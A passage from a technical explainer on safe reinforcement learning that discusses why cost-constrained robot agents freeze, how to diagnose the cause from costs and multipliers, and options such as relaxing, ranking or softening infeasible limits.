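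Xu and colleagues prove that, from any starting policy, the shortfall in return and the violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check. In an infeasible problem, there may be no such policies. Every update then tries to reduce cost, and the robot ends up with its lowest-cost behaviour, which may be waiting.

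A switching robot takes a reward step as soon as its cost is low enough, whereas the primal-dual robot in the earlier example, with λ = 100, had to wait 1,200 updates for λ to fall to 40. On two small control tasks, with ten seeds each, CRPO kept costs almost exactly at their limits, while a primal-dual method with a tuned step size overshot or undershot. But in *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran CRPO and six other safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks with a limit of 25, and none was best on all of them.

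With d = 0 and no tolerance, any collision triggers a cost step. A tolerance of 0.05 gives the yard robot an effective limit of 0.05 and a return of 2, compared with a return of 0 for a robot that always waits.

### How recovery can freeze an agent

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, whose method SB-TRPO came up earlier, use an example with two states to show how recovery can go wrong at a limit of zero. In the yard it would look like this. The robot goes onto a footbridge with probability x and otherwise waits at the gate. On the bridge it makes a costly mistake with probability y, and otherwise it crosses safely and earns a reward. The best policy always uses the bridge and never makes a mistake, so x = 1 and y = 0. The expected cost is

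J_c = xy

The robot can lower this product by making fewer mistakes or by using the bridge less, and recovery does both. Wagner and colleagues prove that x never rises. If an update did raise x, combining the old x with the new y would give a policy that is closer to the old one and has a lower cost, so the update could not have been the best way to reduce cost.

Recovery also never ends, because a policy that never makes a mistake is infinitely far from one that sometimes does in the form of the KL divergence that they use. As a result, y keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A robot that starts by using the bridge on one trip in ten will therefore never use it more often, even when it makes a mistake only once in a million crossings. The early-learning trap described before required crossing to score badly, but here the robot stays away from the bridge even after crossing has become safe.

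How far x falls depends on how clumsy the robot is at the start. If the recovery steps are very small and y starts at y₀, the odds of using the bridge, x/(1 − x), eventually shrink to (1 − y₀) times their starting value. A robot that starts at x = 0.5 ends up using the bridge on 44% of trips if y₀ = 0.2, and on 9% if y₀ = 0.9. In the second case, about four-fifths of the initial reduction in cost comes from avoiding the bridge rather than learning to cross it.

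With a positive limit, such as d = 0.05, recovery instead stops once xy is low enough, and CPO can then raise x as the robot gets better at crossing.

Other repairs to CPO also rely on the limit being positive. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) introduces C-TRPO, which shrinks the trust region near the limit so that it contains only feasible policies. *CSPO* (2026) describes the resulting updates as conservative but stable. If the policy breaks the limit, C-TRPO takes steps that only reduce the cost. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that starts unsafe can get stuck at the limit, so they continue the recovery until the cost is below 0.8d, where d is the limit. When d = 0, 0.8d is also zero, so this fix does nothing.

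Sun and colleagues subtract σ × max(0, J_c − d) from the return instead of using a separate recovery step. Every policy is allowed, but violations lower its objective value. If σ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier, the solution stays the same. When d = 0 and costs are non-negative, however, the term is an ordinary cost penalty with weight σ, so it can discourage an unskilled learner from acting, as other cost penalties can.

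### Asking for only part of the reduction

Wagner and colleagues keep the limit of zero and change how much each update must achieve. Let m_k be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region around π_k. The ideal SB-TRPO update is:

maximise J_r(π) subject to

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − m_k) and D(π_k, π) ≤ δ

Each update must therefore achieve a fraction β of the largest possible cost reduction, and can use the remaining freedom to raise the return. The update is a recovery step when β = 1, and only has to avoid raising the cost when β = 0.

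A robot on the footbridge with x = 0.1 and y = 0.2 has a cost of 0.02. For one particular step size, full recovery brings it to x = 0.092 and y = 0.119, with a cost of about 0.011. With β = 0.75, the cost has to fall only to about 0.013, which a policy in the same trust region achieves with x = 0.108 and y = 0.12. The robot can then use the bridge more often while it learns to cross it more safely.

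For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove two results about the ideal update, from any starting policy:

- If 0 < β ≤ 1, the cost converges to the lowest cost that any policy achieves.
- If 0 < β < 1, the return also converges to the highest return among the policies with that lowest cost.

The second proof compares each update with a mixture that keeps a share 1 − β of the current behaviour and takes the rest from a better policy. When β < 1, the mixture still contains some of the current mistakes, so it stays a finite distance from the current policy and eventually lies within the trust region. When β = 1, the mixture is just the better policy, which may be infinitely far away. The footbridge example shows that the guarantee itself fails at β = 1, not just this proof.

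The theorem does not guarantee that a robot will move. In the original yard, waiting is the only behaviour with zero cost, so SB-TRPO would converge to waiting. It would do the same where waiting has a cost of 0.08, since that is the lowest cost available. The method also does not directly support a positive limit such as 0.5. It helps when a safe and useful policy exists but takes practice to learn.

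The version that trains neural networks is also cruder than the ideal one. It computes the best step for reward alone and the best step for cost alone, then mixes them. If the reward step would raise the cost by A and the cost step would lower it by M, the cost step gets the share

μ = max(0, (A + βM) / (A + M))

With A = 0.02, M = 0.04 and β = 0.75, μ is 0.83 and the predicted cost falls by 0.03, which is three-quarters of M. With β = 1, μ is always 1. These predictions are linear and come from samples, and the algorithm's final check on each step requires only that the estimated cost does not rise. A second theorem guarantees that sufficiently small steps with exact gradients won't lower the return, but only if the pure cost step would not lower it. That condition can fail when the quickest way to cut costs is to back away from the task.

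### Ten baselines at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They set the cost limit to zero and trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds. (They left out switching methods such as CRPO because no public code was available.) They report two measures:

- *Safety probability* is the share of runs with no cost at all.
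- *Safe reward* is the average return over all runs, counting every run with any cost as zero.

The table gives safety probability first, then safe reward. TRPO-Lagrangian is a primal-dual method that uses a trust region.

| Task | SB-TRPO, β = 0.75 | CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 0.68, 1.6 | 0.86, −1.3 | 0.88, −2.2 | 0.79, 0.09 |
| Point Push | 0.79, 0.33 | 0.77, −1.2 | 0.83, −1.4 | 0.78, −0.49 |
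| Car Circle | 0.99, 7.5 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.54 | 0.81, 11 |
| Hopper Velocity | 1.0, 860 | 1.0, 880 | 1.0, 4.2 | 0.60, 72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98, 48 | 0.99, −3.8 | 0.97, −18 | 0.33, 1.3 |

Car Circle is the clearest case of recovery holding an agent back. CPO and SB-TRPO were equally safe, but CPO's return was about an eighth as high. Most CPO and C-TRPO updates were at 90 degrees or more to the direction that raises the return, so they left the return unchanged or lowered it. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees. In videos, the CPO and C-TRPO cars went back and forth near the centre instead of circling. On the swimming task, the CPO and C-TRPO robots sometimes moved backwards or stayed in place. But recovery does not always have this effect, since CPO did slightly better than SB-TRPO on the hopping task.

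In Point Goal, where a robot must drive to a target among hazards, SB-TRPO made more progress than CPO but was less safe. 32% of its runs included a violation, compared with 14% for CPO, and its average cost was 18, about twice CPO's 9.3. Neither method came close to the limit of zero. A robot that started clear of the hazards and stood still would have a safe reward of about 0 and a safety probability near 1, which beats CPO on both measures. The CPO robot was therefore not strictly idle, since its negative return comes from moving away from the target. The result shows that SB-TRPO kept the robot working, but not that someone who cannot accept any violation should prefer it to a robot that stays parked.

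Safe reward is also a lenient measure, because a run with a violation counts as zero, the same as a run in which nothing happened. A violation therefore improves the score of an agent with a negative return. On Point Goal, the baseline FOCOPS had a safe reward of 2.2, higher than SB-TRPO's, although about two-thirds of its runs included a violation.

Part of SB-TRPO's advantage may not come from β. The baselines estimate future reward and cost with learned critics, while the main version of SB-TRPO uses observed totals. When Wagner and colleagues gave SB-TRPO critics too, its safe reward on the swimming task fell from 48 to 0.67 at the same β. But on Point Goal, the version with critics did just as well once they raised β to 0.8. They also chose β after a small search, but ran the baselines with a software library's default settings.

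In theory, every β strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same final cost and return. But in the experiments, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 increased safety and reduced reward in a nearly linear trade-off. After 20 million steps, β still worked much like a penalty weight, so an engineer has to choose it as carefully as one.

### The same methods with a limit of 15

Wagner and colleagues also raised the cost limit from zero to 15 for four of the baselines on four tasks. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11. Because only the limit had changed, this is strong evidence that the limit of zero had been holding both methods back. CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.54, and C-TRPO's from 0.97 to 0.69. Wagner and colleagues' statement that the looser limit brought no substantial gain in reward on the easier tasks is not true of these two methods on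 Car Circle.

With a positive cost limit, C-TRPO was almost as safe as SB-TRPO on Point Goal, with a safety probability of 0.66 compared with 0.68, and it earned three quarters as much safe reward (1.2 compared with 1.6). On Point Push it earned slightly more than SB-TRPO but was much less safe, with a safety probability of 0.58 compared with 0.79.

On the swimming task, a cost limit of 15 was far too loose, and all four baselines broke the speed limit in almost every run. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires an average cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the speed and circle tasks. They object to positive limits partly because the engineer must find a suitable value for each task. Their test used the same limit for every task, so it doesn't show how well CPO or C-TRPO would do on the swimming task with a limit such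 as 0.5.

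## How can you tell that an agent has frozen, and why?

Low cost with low return is a reason to check whether an agent has frozen, but it doesn't prove that it has. A robot that never leaves the gate has a low cost and a low return, but so does a robot that wanders around the yard without hitting or delivering anything. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), several baselines had few safety violations on a large map but never learned to solve the task. Their return and violation curves alone don't show whether the agents stood still or wandered.

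### The idle baseline

The easiest check is to script an idle policy and run it on the same task as the trained one. The idle policy's return is often not zero. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid must walk under a low ceiling, and its reward per step is its forward speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. Standing still for 500 steps would earn nearly 500, which could look like progress to someone who assumed that an idle robot earns nothing. The humanoid's idle policy should hold a standing pose, because a humanoid that applies no torque falls over and ends the run. Idling may also incur a cost, as in the yard where forklifts hit the waiting robot.

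Matching the idle return doesn't prove that a robot is idle. In Wagner and colleagues' tests with a cost limit of zero, the method of Tessler and colleagues had an average return of −0.00026 on Point Goal, almost exactly what a robot parked clear of the hazards would get. About 85% of its runs had no cost, but the average cost across all runs was 12, so the remaining runs must have averaged about 80. The robot may have drifted into hazards and stayed there, or gains in some runs may have cancelled losses in others.

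A scripted competent policy is worth running too. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, suggests checking whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward and whether a scripted expert solves the task. If the expert fails, the simulator or the reward may be at fault, in which case no change to the cost limit will help. In the yard, a scripted detour beats waiting at λ = 10, so a robot that waits at that weight has not found the best policy.

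### What to measure

Five measurements separate freezing from other failures that produce similar returns and costs.

| Measurement | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Distance moved, in total and towards the goal | Standing still from wandering or backing away |
| Share of runs that complete the task | Useful movement from mere movement |
| Size of the actions, before and after any safety filter | A policy that outputs no movement from one that a filter blocks |
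| Episode length | Waiting out the run from crashing early |
| Collisions per attempted crossing | Driving carefully from rarely driving |

A safety filter replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, so a robot can stand still while its policy keeps proposing to move. Bista recommends logging both actions and computing the gap between them:

‖proposed − executed‖ / (‖proposed‖ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A large gap means that the filter determines much of the agent's behavior. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a related failure with a recovery policy that takes over when a four-legged robot is about to fall. In one rejected variant, the robot briefly learned to balance but never got beyond the states where the recovery policy kept it. Its average return alone would not have shown this.

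The last row of the table matters because a robot can lower its average cost just by crossing less often. If it waits on 95% of trips and goes direct on the other 5%, its cost is 0.05, half that of always taking the detour. Yet it averages one collision per crossing, ten times the detour's rate. *SafeManip* (2026) similarly counts robot arms' violations per safety-relevant event as well as per run. Failed runs had about 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per event as successful ones, so an arm that fails its task is not necessarily being cautious.

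### What benchmarks leave out

Many published comparisons omit most of these measurements. For their main results, Tomilin and colleagues report each final policy's reward and cost, averaged over 128 runs, and count a policy as safe if its cost is below 25, so a robot that stays still would usually count as safe. The primal-dual method that met the limit most often in their tests also did not reach high rewards, but the summary doesn't include how much its robots moved.

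Normalised scores can make an idle policy even harder to spot. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a standard protocol for agents that learn from recorded data. The protocol rescales return so that the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best scores 1, and it divides cost by the limit. If recorded returns in the yard ranged from −10 to 10, a parked robot with a return of 0 would score a respectable 0.5 for return and a perfect 0 for cost. Wagner and colleagues' safe reward is more informative, because a parked robot in the original yard scores zero on it.

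Some benchmarks for robots that follow spoken or written instructions measure success and safety together. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts runs into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. A frozen robot's runs are safe failures, but so are those of a careful robot that runs out of time. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rate, the safety rate and the share of runs that succeed unsafely. A robot that never moved would have no unsafe successes, which is the best possible score, so only its success rate of zero would reveal the problem.

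### Four causes and their traces

Once the measurements show that the robot really is idle, or nearly so, its cost and multiplier help to explain why.

| Cause | Cost | Multiplier λ | What gets the robot moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is best under the limit | At the limit | Roughly steady | A looser limit |
| No policy meets the limit | Above the limit, even after training on cost alone | Keeps rising | A limit that some useful policy can meet |
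| The multiplier has overshot | Below the limit | Positive and falling | Time, or a lower λ |
| Learning is trapped | Below the limit | Low or zero | A competent starting policy |

**Waiting is best.** If the robot can randomise, waiting on every trip is rarely optimal when there is room below the limit, because it could earn more by crossing occasionally. With a limit of 0.005 in the original yard, the best policy takes the detour on 5% of trips, for a return of 0.2. Most observers would call that robot frozen, even though its policy is optimal under the limit.

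**No policy meets the limit.** λ rises in this case, but it also rises while an agent is still looking for a feasible policy, so a rising λ alone doesn't show that none exists. λ can also hold steady when no policy meets the limit, because some software caps the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues, for example, list a maximum of 100 for one of their update methods. If λ is at its cap while the cost is above the limit, the engineer should treat it as still rising.

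**The multiplier has overshot.** By complementary slackness, training has not reached a solution if λ is positive while the cost is below the limit. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a library of safe-learning algorithms, warns that a large initial λ or a large step size can lead to low reward. An idle robot has no collisions, so λ falls by ηd per update, and the freeze should last (λ − threshold)/(ηd) updates, until λ reaches the freezing threshold.

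**Learning is trapped.** The agent may stay idle long after λ has fallen below that threshold. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in a maze with two paths. The short path occasionally has a very high cost, while the long one has a fixed cost within the limit. The risk-averse agent should have taken the long path, but it took neither. The paper attributes this to cautious exploration, which led the agent to overestimate the long path's cost. You can test this explanation by running a scripted policy along the long path and comparing the measured cost with the agent's estimate.

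### The tests, from cheapest to most expensive

**Running the idle baseline** can rule out infeasibility without any training. If the idle policy meets every limit, the problem is feasible. If it doesn't, as will happen whenever a success rate is required, another policy still might, so the engineer should also try the scripted competent policy.

**Training on cost alone.** An engineer can test whether the limit is feasible by removing the reward and training the agent only to reduce cost. If the cost falls below the limit, some policy is feasible, so infeasibility doesn't explain a rising λ in the original run. If the cost levels off above the limit in several long runs, the limit is likely, but not certain, to be infeasible. This test can't explain why an agent that meets the limit is idle, because an agent trained on cost alone gets no reward for doing the task.

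The engineer can **sweep the cost limit** by training new agents at several limits, including the original one. Spoor and colleagues' multiplier updates gave a return of 6.62 on a goal-reaching task at a limit of 10, and 22.83 at a limit of 25. On a button-pressing task, the return rose from 0.47 to 5.59. Tomilin and colleagues found that return fell much more when they tightened the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they loosened it from 25 to 35. A sweep that only loosens the limit can therefore miss this sharp drop.

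If an agent moves when trained at a looser limit, the old limit may not have been what froze it, because a looser limit also makes λ fall faster and gives a clumsy learner more time to practise. The engineer should check whether the moving policy meets the *old* limit. Suppose a robot waits at a limit of 0.2, and a new one trained at 0.5 takes the detour, with a cost of 0.1. The detour was also allowed at 0.2, so waiting was not optimal there. But if every useful policy in the sweep costs more than 0.2, the old limit remains a plausible explanation. The engineer should also repeat the run at the original limit, because each new run resets λ. If the agent moves this time, the first run may just have had a bad multiplier or an unlucky seed.

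**The engineer can restart from a policy trained without the constraint**, first training an agent on reward alone and then continuing with the cost limit switched on. If the unconstrained agent doesn't learn the task, the limit cannot be the whole problem. When Tomilin and colleagues trained agents from camera images, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks, including the method that ignored costs. On two easy tasks with ordinary sensor readings, the unconstrained agent already met the limit, so the limit didn't separate good methods from bad ones.

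They also tried the full restart on the hardest versions of four tasks, using half of the training steps for each stage. It helped a two-legged walker cross a path with hazards, where agents trained directly had been too cautious and left much of the cost limit unused. It did not improve on direct training in a goal-reaching task. In a task where an arm reached for targets, all but one of the methods exceeded the limit after the restart. A successful restart shows that the original training missed a better policy. If the restart fails, a better policy may still exist, because the unconstrained agent may have learned habits that are hard to make safe.

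A restart normally resets λ too, which could correct an overshoot on its own. To separate the two effects, the engineer should also restart the *frozen* policy with the same new λ and train it for just as long. If both robots cross after training, the old λ probably caused the freeze. If only the competent one does, learning was trapped.

For a small problem, finding an exact solution may take less computation than a restart. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) compared learned routes with ones from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task using a known model. The learned routes were broadly similar but more conservative. The paper suggests that this was because training started from a maximally safe policy.

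### How seeds and short runs mislead

An average over random seeds can differ from the result of every individual run. Suppose three of five yard robots wait and two always go direct. Their average return of 4 and average cost of 0.4 look like the results of a sensible policy under a limit of 0.5, even though three robots are frozen and two have twice the allowed cost. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of such a spread. Its primal-dual baseline for balancing a pendulum violated the safety condition 43% of the time on average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Engineers should therefore plot every seed separately.

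Three seeds can also agree by chance. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval on a final score averaged about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

Ordinary training settings can produce the same symptoms as a harsh cost limit, which makes it easy to blame the limit by mistake. One such setting controls how far the policy can move in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues changed only this setting on a pushing task, from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward of three safe-learning methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

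In a short run, it is hard to tell whether an agent is trapped or just learning slowly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, notes that a flat reward at the start is normal. It also describes a run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because every attempt at the task failed, so there was nothing to reinforce. More training would not have helped, but an easier task could have. Counting both attempts and successes distinguishes this case from freezing, because the model kept attempting the task and the frozen robot does not.

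### Four invented logs

The following logs are invented. Each covers 1,000 updates in the yard with η = 0.1. Forklifts can hit the waiting robot only in log 2.

| | Log 1 | Log 2 | Log 3 | Log 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the idle baseline | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of trips with a crossing | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Average return | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
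| Average cost | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0 | about 0 |
| λ, first and last update | 40, 40 | 210, 213 | 95, 45 | 0, 0 |

**In log 1, the limit requires the robot to freeze.** The idle baseline meets the limit, so the problem is feasible. The cost is at the limit and λ is steady at the freezing threshold, which suggests that the robot is crossing as often as the limit allows. In a sweep, a robot trained at a limit of 0.05 crosses on half its trips and earns a return of 2, but its cost is ten times the old limit. A robot restarted from the direct route also ends up crossing on 5% of trips. The engineer needs many trips to see any of this, because at 0.005 collisions per trip, an evaluation of 128 trips would record no collisions about half the time, and the cost would seem to be well below the limit.

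**In Log 2, no policy meets the limit.** The idle baseline has a cost of 0.08 and the scripted detour 0.1, so neither is feasible. Five long training runs that minimize only cost all settle at 0.08. During constrained training, λ rises by 0.003 per update, which is η times the 0.03 by which the cost exceeds the limit. When the engineer raises the limit to 0.1, λ stops rising and the robot takes the detour.

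**Log 3: the multiplier has overshot.** The robot has no collisions, and λ is falling by 0.05 per update, the fastest it can at this limit. λ should reach 40 in another 100 updates. The engineer lets training continue, and the robot begins to take the detour after 120 updates. If the robot had stayed at the gate, it would have been too early to call it trapped, because a robot as clumsy as the earlier learner would not gain from crossing until λ fell to 2.5, 850 updates after the end of the log.

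**In log 4, learning is trapped.** This log is the easiest to misread because the cost is below the limit and λ is zero, as they would be in a solved problem where the limit made no difference. But at λ = 0 collisions carry no penalty, and the robot's return is still almost zero, while the scripted detour's is 4. The robot attempted only three crossings in 10,000 trips, too few to learn from. The engineer restarts two robots with λ = 0, one from the frozen policy and one from the direct route. The first is still at the gate after 5,000 updates, while the second settles at an average return of 6.67 and a cost of 0.5.

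## What can be done when no policy meets the limit?

When no policy meets the limit, someone has to change the limit, change the task or the surroundings, or accept a violation. Each option means giving something up. In log 2, for example, the engineer got the robot moving by raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.1, which doubled the number of collisions allowed.

In the scaled-up version of that yard, the cost is 0.8 for waiting, 1 for the detour and 10 for the direct route, and the limit is 0.5.

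| Response | What the robot does | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the smallest violation | Waits | 0 | 0.8 |
| Raise the limit to 1 | Takes the detour | 4 | 1 |
| Fence the gate off, so that waiting costs nothing and the detour still costs 1 | Takes the detour on half its trips and otherwise waits | 2 | 0.5 |
| Keep the robot out of the yard | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two responses meet the original limit. If the smallest violation is accepted, the robot in this example delivers nothing and still exceeds the limit by 60%.

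Whoever set the limit should choose among these responses. The insurer may know what a collision costs, and the owner may know whether they can afford a fence, but neither fact appears in the reward or the cost signal. An algorithm can work out the trade-offs of each option. If it relaxes the limit on its own, however, it changes the safety requirement, and the training log may then show success against a limit that nobody approved. Some limits were only guesses. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, mention product managers who want one metric to rise without another falling by more than some percentage, a limit that is often inaccurate and may be infeasible. Raising a limit like that is less serious than raising one that protects people, but the product manager should still make the decision.

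### Paying for a relaxation

In resilient constrained reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues let the algorithm choose a relaxation ξ of the limit along with the policy, and charge it for doing so:

maximise J_r(π) − h(ξ) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d + ξ

The engineer chooses h, a convex function that is zero when ξ = 0. (The original uses quantities that must stay above their limits, so its signs are reversed.) *Resilient Control* (2020) contains an earlier version of the idea and contrasts it with a standard optimisation technique. Solvers often relax constraints temporarily to find a feasible starting point, then try to reduce every relaxation to zero. A resilient controller is designed to keep some relaxations, because the disruption is too severe for the system to keep operating without them.

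Let V(ξ) be the best return under the limit d + ξ. V is concave, so each further bit of relaxation gains less return, while its price h′(ξ) rises or stays the same. The best relaxation is where the two are equal. The gain is the slope of the cost-return frontier, which is also the multiplier, so at the optimum

h′(ξ*) = λ*

Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium. They prove that one exists, and that it is unique if h is strictly convex. For h(ξ) = αξ²/2, the condition becomes ξ* = λ*/α. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the same formula for training neural networks.

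The frontier in the infeasible yard has a slope of 20 (4/0.2) between waiting and the detour, and about 0.67 (6/9) between the detour and the direct route. The result depends on α as follows.

| α | Relaxed limit | Multiplier | What the robot does | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.67 | Takes the detour, goes direct on 2% of trips | 4.11 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 10 | Takes the detour | 4 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 20 | Takes the detour on half its trips, otherwise waits | 2 |
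| 100 | 0.8 | 30 | Waits | 0 |

At α = 20, the detour needs a relaxation of 0.5, which has a marginal penalty of 20 × 0.5 = 10. Moving from the detour towards waiting would lose 20 units of return for every unit of cost saved, which is more than the penalty, so the robot stays on the detour. At α = 100, the same relaxation has a marginal penalty of 50, so the robot switches to waiting. No behaviour has a lower cost than waiting, so the robot still needs a relaxation of 0.3, with a marginal penalty of 30.

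Relaxing the limit therefore gives the problem a solution in both cases, but at α = 100 the robot still stands at the gate. The log looks normal because the multiplier is steady and the robot meets its relaxed limit. Choosing α is also no easier here than choosing a fixed penalty weight. The robot always takes the detour for any α between 1.33 and 40, and for any fixed weight between 0.67 and 20, so both ranges span a factor of 30.

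A quadratic price has a less obvious effect, which is to relax limits that were feasible all along. The first small relaxation costs almost nothing, so the algorithm always buys some if the multiplier is positive. In the original yard, with d = 0.5 and α = 100, the robot ends up with a cost of 0.567. The regularised multiplier described earlier produced the same excess with τ = 0.01, and for the same reason. Putting ξ = λ/α into the multiplier update gives

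λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d − λ/α))

which pulls λ towards zero exactly as that method does, with τ = 1/α.

A linear penalty, h(ξ) = wξ for ξ ≥ 0, leaves a feasible limit unchanged unless its multiplier would exceed w. With w = 10, the original yard keeps its limit of 0.5, and the robot in the infeasible yard takes the detour. However, the method's strongest guarantee doesn't cover a linear penalty, because it requires h to curve upwards everywhere.

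### What the guarantees cover

The infeasible yard fails Slater's condition, but the relaxed problem satisfies it if some policy has a cost strictly below the limit after some relaxation. Waiting with a relaxation of 0.4 is enough, so the optimal multiplier is bounded. At α = 20, the detour with a relaxation of 0.6 gives an upper bound of 11 on λ*, close to its true value of 10. Without relaxation, λ passed 300 and kept rising.

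Ding and colleagues give two algorithms. The first updates the policy, the relaxation ξ and the multiplier λ together, raising ξ whenever λ exceeds the marginal penalty for relaxing the limit. Averaged over T updates, its shortfall from the optimum and its constraint violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of states. The second also uses a prediction of the next gradient, which damps oscillation. Its latest policy and relaxation come within ε of optimal after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², assuming that a run can start in any state and that all optimal policies share the same state visitation frequencies.

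Both theorems measure violation against the relaxed limit. They do not bound the gap between the final cost and d, which depends on h and on the problem.

The experiments are small and use infeasible limits throughout:

- On a random problem with 20 states and five actions, one score had to reach 8, although no policy could get above 5.56. The second algorithm converged to the right relaxation at all three prices tested. The first oscillated at the lowest price.
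- An agent moving among three locations had to collect a discounted total of 7 at one and 9 at another, earning 1 and 1.2 per step there. A run contains 10 discounted steps, and the two requirements would take 7 + 7.5 = 14.5. Each is feasible alone. The algorithms relaxed one more than the other, although the price was the same for both.
- On a 10-by-10 grid with similar requirements, a method without relaxation learned a policy that ignored the area the reward was for. With relaxation, the robot divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward.

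The third result is the closest to the frozen robot, because trying to meet impossible limits had displaced work on the task. None of the tests used neural networks or noisy samples, so they confirm the theory more than they show how the method would work on a real robot.

An engineer can use the method and still leave the decision with people by agreeing on a ceiling for ξ before training. With a ceiling of 0.2, the limit in the infeasible yard can rise only to 0.7. No policy meets that limit, so λ climbs as before and the engineer has to go back to the insurer. The final report should compare the robot's cost with both d and d + ξ.

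### Ranking the limits

When limits conflict, an engineer can rank them instead of setting a penalty for each one. Suppose the robot in the original yard must average at most 0.05 collisions and deliver on at least 90% of trips. No policy can do both. If collisions come first, the robot takes the detour on half its trips and delivers on 50%. If deliveries come first, it takes the detour on 90% of trips and averages 0.09 collisions. The order alone determines whether the robot misses the delivery target or exceeds the collision limit, so choosing the order is as much a safety decision as choosing the limits.

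With a longer list of limits, the first step is to find out how many can be met together. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests adding them one at a time, most important first, until no policy meets them all. A faster variant tries the first half of the list, then the first three quarters if a policy meets those limits or the first quarter if none does. For 16 limits, this takes at most five rounds of training instead of 16, but one badly trained policy can make the search continue in the wrong part of the list.

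Ranking objectives can also freeze a robot if no level of the top objective counts as good enough. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove that their algorithms converge to policies that maximise a first reward and, among the policies that do so, maximise a second. They also apply the algorithms to safety constraints. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the underlying assumption that even an infinitesimal gain in the first objective outranks a large gain in the second. If the first objective were to have as few collisions as possible, the robot in either yard would therefore wait forever. With a limit of 0.5, the robot in the original yard can work, because further reductions in collisions don't count once it meets the limit.

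### Letting the multiplier settle

Calian and colleagues soften limits without setting an explicit penalty for exceeding them. Their algorithm, MetaL, is a primal-dual method that also learns the multiplier's step size η. It measures the critic's error in predicting future penalised reward on held-out data, and adjusts η to reduce that error. The adjustment uses a *meta-gradient*, a gradient with respect to a setting of the training algorithm.

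In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, when the limit was feasible, η grew at first and then shrank once the cost was near the limit. When the limit was infeasible, η shrank towards zero while the cost was still too high, so the multiplier stopped rising and the agent learned the best policy for that nearly fixed penalty.

They compared the methods on four simulated control tasks, using eight seeds and a range of cost limits, some of them infeasible. The maximum return was 1,000.

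| Method | Average return | Average excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary primal-dual | 648 | 0.17 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 684 | 0.17 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 385 | 0.18 |
| Fixed weight 100 | 315 | 0.20 |

MetaL halved the excess over the limit with almost no loss of return. A fixed weight of 0.1 did nearly as well, although it failed completely on a humanoid walking task in one setting. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 cut the return by more than half and did not reduce the excess.

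Whether MetaL is better than the ordinary method depends on how bad a violation is. Calian and colleagues subtract 1,000 points per unit of excess, which gives MetaL a score of 678 and the ordinary method 479. If they had subtracted more than about 3,900 points per unit, the ordinary method would have scored higher. They intend MetaL for violations that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as using too much energy.

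For collisions, the way the multiplier settles is a problem in itself. In the infeasible yard, with η starting at 0.1, λ passes 20 after about 380 updates. The robot takes the detour if η shrinks before then and freezes if it shrinks later. The outcome would therefore depend on the critic's prediction error, which is unrelated to how much harm a collision does.

### Some states are infeasible and others are not

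A policy can meet a limit on average cost even if no policy is safe enough from some starting points. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, use emergency braking as an example. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. At 20 metres per second that is 40 metres, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, a collision is unavoidable even though the car has not hit anything yet. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) also distinguishes between a state that is safe now and one from which the policy will stay safe.

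Ma and colleagues set the limit separately for each starting state. The *feasible region* contains the starting states from which some policy meets the limit. For the other states, the algorithm looks for the safest policy available.

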